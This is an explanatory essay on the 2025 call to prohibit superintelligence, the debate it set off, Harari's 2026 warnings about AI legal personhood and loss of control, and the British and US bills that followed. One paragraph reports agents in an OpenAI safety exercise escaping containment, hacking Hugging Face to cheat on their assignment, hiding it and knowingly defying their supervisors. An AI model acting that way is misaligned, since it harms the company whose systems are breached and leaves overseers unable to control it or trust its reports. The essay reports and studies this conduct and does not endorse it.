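Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that it is pleasant to sign because it omits how anyone would carry it out, and that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". Without global coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible. A ban that prevented this would need a global body to enforce it. By Mowshowitz's account, Ball thought a body with nearly unchecked power would be worse than the danger it was supposed to prevent.

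Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. That label is inaccurate, since FLI praises AI tools in the paragraph above the statement. Mowshowitz also noticed that Krishnan does not expect even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person in all areas, to arrive soon, which makes the charge odder.

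Scott Alexander, another blogger, defended stating a value before agreeing on a plan. He argued that people first need to find out that others care, and can then work out specific policies. He also questioned whether a ban would have to take the form Ball assumed, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Ball granted that a comparison with the movement to abolish slavery made some sense. He said he objected to the "until proven safe" rule and its effect on research, and would have stayed silent if the signers had simply written "we shouldn't do this ever".

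This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the drafters added the conditions as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball was wrong about himself and would also have objected to a permanent ban, though in a different way. Ball's position is at least coherent. People can read "never" as a moral declaration, but a ban with conditions for lifting it sounds like a law, so it is reasonable to ask how it would work.

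Tegmark replied that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had settled the legal definition of "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that such restrictions are easier to implement but doubted that this affected the principle.

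The difficulty of enforcement matters because the signers called for a prohibition, and a badly designed prohibition can do more harm than none, so Ball was entitled to ask how it would be designed. That difficulty is no objection to their other claim, that building superintelligence under present conditions would be wrong.

But Ball's choice between a rush to superintelligence and an all-powerful global body is too narrow. A participant named Simeon pointed out that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power in this way. Tristan Harris, who signed the statement and had written the 2023 *New York Times* essay with Harari, gave a diplomatic example. He wrote that Xi Jinping had personally asked for an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control to be added to his last meeting with Joe Biden. Two rival governments can make a promise like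 that without creating a world authority. Checking that neither is secretly training a superintelligence would be much harder, and Ball's worry remains on this point.

Ball mainly preferred practical work that improves the odds a little at a time. Mowshowitz supports such work too but does not expect it to be enough, and he saw no reason for it to rule out a public declaration. Ball offered to discuss the matter live with Tegmark, and the two later debated on the show Doom Debates. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, the host who introduced the recording disclosed that he had signed the statement because he opposes a rush to superintelligence, especially through AI systems that improve themselves.

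### Common knowledge and its price

Defenders of the statement repeatedly stressed common knowledge, meaning people's awareness that others share their concerns. Tegmark told Beck's listeners that many people had admitted to him they were worried but kept quiet for fear of sounding like Luddites. Kokotajlo recalled colleagues at OpenAI saying that the company had to "sell the public on AGI" or people would be angry and not let it be built. If laboratories do worry about public opposition, a large number of visible opponents could affect them even before any government passes a law.

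The approach has a drawback, which Mowshowitz described from experience. He had declined to sign the 2023 pause letter but was glad at first that it existed. He later decided he had been wrong, because critics spent years using the letter to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted that particular pause. Critics could use Krishnan's "Stop AI" label in the same way against the people who signed in 2025. One of Mowshowitz's readers already suspected the signers of wanting to hold AI back more or less forever, and asked whether any technology from fire to the mobile phone had ever met the two conditions. Probably none did in advance, though the scientists who developed such technologies rarely warned that they could cause human extinction.

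Others thought the statement too weak. One signer argued that the prohibition should begin at AGI, because nobody can say which research will lead to AGI without also leading to superintelligence. Anyone who had a machine as capable as a person could add hardware to make it think faster, or run many copies in parallel. Another reader wanted the same ban but doubted that enough people would agree to it yet. If that is right, a stricter statement would probably have drawn fewer signers.

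### Shared concern, different reasons

The list includes both Susan Rice and Steve Bannon, which is good evidence that concern about superintelligence does not depend on party. It is weaker evidence of how common the concern is among prominent people. FLI chose whom to approach and has an interest in variety, and the list does not show who declined.

The signers' reasons also differ widely. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, Bannon says that "we are summoning the demon" and asks whether the "tech bros" or the American people will run the country. Gordon-Levitt, in his comment, complained about AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads". Robinson wrote about human rights and "our common humanity". Harari argues that machines will take over the stories that hold societies together, and he counts religion among those stories. Bannon says that the Holy Spirit makes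 people what they are, so he can hardly accept Harari's account of what is under threat.

The signers' different reasons for supporting a prohibition need not matter while it is in force, but they would become a problem when somebody proposed lifting it. Strong evidence that a superintelligence was controllable might satisfy Russell, who wanted adequate safety measures, but it probably wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that building one means summoning a demon.

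Signing the statement does not show which policy a person wants. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have written a different statement but supported this one because he did not want to quarrel over small differences. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that Bannon later backed a more specific policy, joining more than 60 other Trump allies in May 2026 in asking the president to vet AI before its release. Harari had proposed safety checks before release in 2023, so he and Bannon may agree more on that narrower policy than on their reasons for wanting superintelligence banned.

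## What Harari and lawmakers have done with the idea since

In 2026 Harari spoke about AI in Davos, Lisbon and London, and raised a second concern besides superintelligence, that governments might recognise AI systems as legal persons. Meanwhile, lawmakers in Britain and the United States tried to turn the statement's demand into law, and had to answer questions its signers had left open.

### AI as a legal person

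In his talk at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January, Harari's main question for political leaders was whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. A legal person is anything that can hold property, sue and exercise other rights under the law. Corporations have this status in many countries, as do rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India. Harari called these cases legal fictions because human executives, shareholders or trustees make the decisions when a corporation buys a rival or a god files a lawsuit, whereas an AI could make such decisions by itself.

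Harari had raised the possibility of AIs becoming legal persons in *Homo Deus*, but in Davos he focused more on how one country's decision to recognise them would affect the others. He said that if the United States recognised millions of AIs as persons and they started corporations, every other government would have to let those corporations in or cut itself off from part of the American economy. He added that bots had behaved as persons on social media for at least a decade, and that in ten years it would be too late to decide whether AIs should act as persons in financial markets, courts and churches.

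Harari did not answer his own question on stage, even when the moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, asked him what boundaries he would like to see. In a joint Bloomberg interview that week, he and Max Tegmark of FLI mainly discussed enforceable safety standards, like those for medicines, and a refusal to grant AIs legal personhood. They also distinguished controlling an AI from having it behave well, since an AI could treat people kindly while still governing them.

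A rule against legal personhood for AI would cover systems weaker than superintelligence, which the statement does not. It would also be easier to write, because legislators already decide who counts as a legal person and would not have to measure a system's intelligence. But a company could evade it by keeping a human director who signs whatever the AI recommends.

### Ten years, or 2028

In August Harari talked to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, who had recently interviewed Elon Musk. Musk had predicted that within ten years AI would far surpass the human mind, create great abundance and probably slip out of human control. According to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), Harari thought that on current trends AI was quite likely to far surpass the human mind and slip out of human control, but that neither was inevitable.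 He said humans were still in control in 2026 and could decide what to do next.

According to the introduction to ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, Harari warns that humanity could lose control of AI as early as 2028. But in the translated answer itself he says ten years, as he does in InternetUA's report, so ten years is the more reliable figure.

Even ten years is sooner than 2040 or 2050, the dates he suggested in 2024 for far stronger AI. He does not seem sure of the number. When the journalist Maria Ressa asked him in London on 5 October how much time people had to act, he said nobody had any idea, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

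Harari was scornful of Musk's fatalism because Musk, the richest man in the world and the head of a huge AI company, was telling people that he could do nothing. He also found Musk inconsistent for worrying about a civil war in Britain in twenty years, and about saving money on aid to Africa, while predicting that AI would take over and money would disappear within ten years.

In the interview, Harari also explained how he expects AI to gain control without rebelling. As finance becomes harder to understand, people hand more decisions to machines, which devise financial instruments that are even harder to understand. After a crash, nobody could explain to a president what had gone wrong, and people would have to follow the AI's instructions blindly. He argued that trust is already moving from humans to algorithms, citing people who distrust bankers but trust cryptocurrency, and people who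 distrust editors but take their news from a social media feed. The second example is better. Cryptocurrency is a poor example because people wrote its rules and the software only applies them.

### "Obviously not what we advocate"

Ressa also asked Harari whether the world should stop or pause AI development. "This is obviously not what we advocate," he answered, saying that AI can do a lot of good in medicine, transport and schools. He objected to the race to superintelligence, which he called unsafe and "almost religious".

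He can say this and still back a prohibition, because the statement would prohibit only superintelligence. The distinction between superintelligence and other AI is harder to apply in a laboratory. A company that trains a larger general model to give better medical advice will probably also make it better at programming, persuasion and AI research. Harari suggested in London that people could focus on "using existing AIs" for good purposes. Taken literally, this would mean building no stronger models at all, a longer pause than the six months requested in the 2023 letter. He was probably speaking loosely. He also spoke of the *race*, which could end without a prohibition if companies slowed down, but under the statement even a single careful laboratory with no competitors would have to stop developing superintelligence.

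The most consistent version of Harari's position is that companies may keep improving AI for particular jobs but must not build general systems that would outperform everyone.

### Chickens and humans

Harari told the London audience why he thinks superintelligence is unsafe. He knows of no case in history or evolution of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens don't control humans, and he expects the intelligence gap between humans and AI to be at least as large as the one between chickens and humans. If so, people would not be able to control a superintelligence.

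There are counterexamples if "control" has its ordinary meaning. Babies get adults to feed them at three in the morning. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite with no intelligence, makes infected rats less afraid of cats. Rulers command generals and scientists who are cleverer than they are. Harari could fairly answer that these cases are narrow or fragile. The parasite changes only one behaviour, and he has often pointed out how many Roman emperors lost power to their subordinates. The baby has no power over its parents, but it succeeds because they want to look after it. People might get a superintelligence to look after them too, if they could make it care about them. They would have to get that right without evolution's help, and they would gain a good guardian rather than the control that the statement requires.

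A deeper problem is that the argument fits badly with Harari's own view that humans dominate the planet through large-scale cooperation. On that view, people rule chickens through farms, markets and property law, and only partly through individual cleverness. Whether AI takes control would then depend heavily on whether it gains power over such institutions. This makes his warning about legal personhood more persuasive than his warning about chickens. According to InternetUA, he said something similar in August, that what matters is whether people let AI's intellectual superiority turn into political and social control. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that superior intelligence always wins, unless people decide before anyone builds such an AI.

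The comparison with animals is also weak because chickens did not design humans, choose their goals or keep a switch to turn them off. The people who train an AI can do all of these things, though imperfectly. Harari made a better argument in a July interview in Lisbon (Jiménez Barca, 2026, *Yuval Noah Harari*). He said that an AI weapon could invent another weapon that nobody had known, and recalled how Google's AlphaGo beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016 with a new way of playing. Overseers have trouble guarding against methods they cannot imagine. But AlphaGo also shows that a machine can be far better than people at one task and remain completely under their control, because it could do nothing except play Go.

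Recent evidence supports Harari's case better than examples from animals or board games do. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. Engineers had designed and trained these agents but still failed to contain them. This single incident is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do, but it involved real AI systems disobeying instructions.

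If Harari's argument were sound, scientists could never truthfully agree that superintelligence was controllable, and the statement's prohibition would last forever. He can sign a conditional ban while expecting nobody will ever meet the conditions. But his reasoning better supports a permanent ban, which two American lawmakers proposed in September.

### From a sentence to a bill

The demand first reappeared in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, released in March 2026, which lists the prohibition and its two conditions among 33 principles. Several of the other principles closely match Harari's views. One rejects legal personhood for AI and adds that nobody should design systems that would deserve it. Another requires AI to identify itself as artificial, as he had proposed in 2023. The declaration also requires an off-switch, which he had thought would be useless once AI was everywhere.

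The declaration has 908 individual signers and the support of 313 organisations. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed again, but it is unclear whether Harari did. The most surprising signer is Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, since the heads of the main US laboratories had not signed the 2025 statement. In November he and Harari discussed a future of vastly greater intelligence in *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a video in Microsoft's magazine, The Humanist Review. Suleyman's signature suggests that a company can endorse the prohibition in principle while still developing advanced AI.

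The statement's wording also reached the US Senate that month. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wanted to halt the construction of new AI data centres, which inspectors can find much more easily than they can recognise a superintelligence. A draft of the bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) quotes the October sentence almost in full and attributes it to Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) followed on 25 March.

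In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* cautions that private members' bills, which backbenchers bring without the government, very rarely become law because parliament gives them so little time.

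### The Sanders–Casar bill and the problem of definition

On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, described a permanent ban on superintelligence, a temporary pause on other advanced AI and a search for international agreements. The ban has no conditions for lifting it, so it would stay in force even if scientists and the public both changed their minds.

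The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from the day of the announcement, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill they introduced on 23 September instead covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Both versions also cover any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

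| Text | What the AI must do | At which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | Significantly outperform all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | Match or exceed human performance | A broad range |
| Bill, 23 September 2026 | Exceed human performance | Most |

An AI that drafts contracts, diagnoses illness, writes software and translates novels about as well as a competent professional, but cannot run a company, would be a superintelligence under the September summary, and its makers could go to prison. The bill would not cover it, because it only equals people. If an upgrade made it a little better than most professionals in most fields, the bill would probably apply, but the statement still would not, because the best specialists could beat it and it would fail at some tasks completely. Much also depends on whether "human" means an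 average adult or the world's leading expert. If it means an average adult, the AI models of 2026 arguably met the summary's definition already.

The bill also bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a clause that may matter more than the bill's definition of superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

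Del Schlangen attacked this clause in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason. Schlangen points out that the first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and that the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If the sponsors are right about the models, their bill would outlaw those models. The ban also covers possessing and funding such systems, and the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

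Schlangen's criticism is hard to answer. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. But a hospital whose AI doctor ran on one of the best current models might be using a banned system. The sponsors could reasonably reply that a law should cover dangerous traits before superintelligence arrives, but then they should say that they are proposing to ban much of today's advanced AI.

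The pause has a clearer threshold. Stan reports that it covers systems whose training takes 10^25 or more calculations, a number that a company can estimate before training starts. But computing power only roughly indicates ability, and better methods may produce a dangerous system with less of it.

Dean Ball had complained that the statement's signers never described enforcement. For enforcement, Sanders and Casar proposed a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would review companies' plans before development, approve advanced systems before release and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

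Several AI company employees supported the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and the day before it was introduced, Donald Trump had told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. He would first need to define that term, which Schlangen found the larger bill uses once and never defines.

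Harari is not known to have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, Sobel's bill or any other. The permanent ban fits his argument about control. But twelve days after the bill was introduced, he told the London audience that he did not want to stop AI and wanted people to use existing systems, which does not fit the ban on precursors.

### Where the two conditions stand

On 30 November, The Next Web reported, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also suggested that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The safeguard requirement would partly meet the statement's first condition, but their proposal would let developers approach superintelligence in stages, while the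 statement would make them wait for broad scientific agreement and public consent.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law to slow the development of advanced AI. Safety experts objected that the law would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar repeated the call for a ban (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 1 December 2026).

The first condition, scientific consensus, has not been met. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who backed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". As a supporter of the bill, he may not be typical of AI researchers, but his view shows that informed people still disagree about whether superintelligence can be developed safely. The UN-backed panel's September warning about safeguards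 is broader evidence that scientists have not reached agreement.

Public buy-in is missing too, at least in the United States. FLI surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone had proved it safe. Asked how AI should be developed, 80% preferred human control with strong oversight, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. FLI's *New Poll* (2026) explains that respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, a method that can make opinion look firmer than it is. FLI's October 2025 poll put opposition at 64%, but it asked a different question of a different group, so the two figures don't show that opposition grew. Both polls found clear majorities against going ahead without proof or confirmation of safety.
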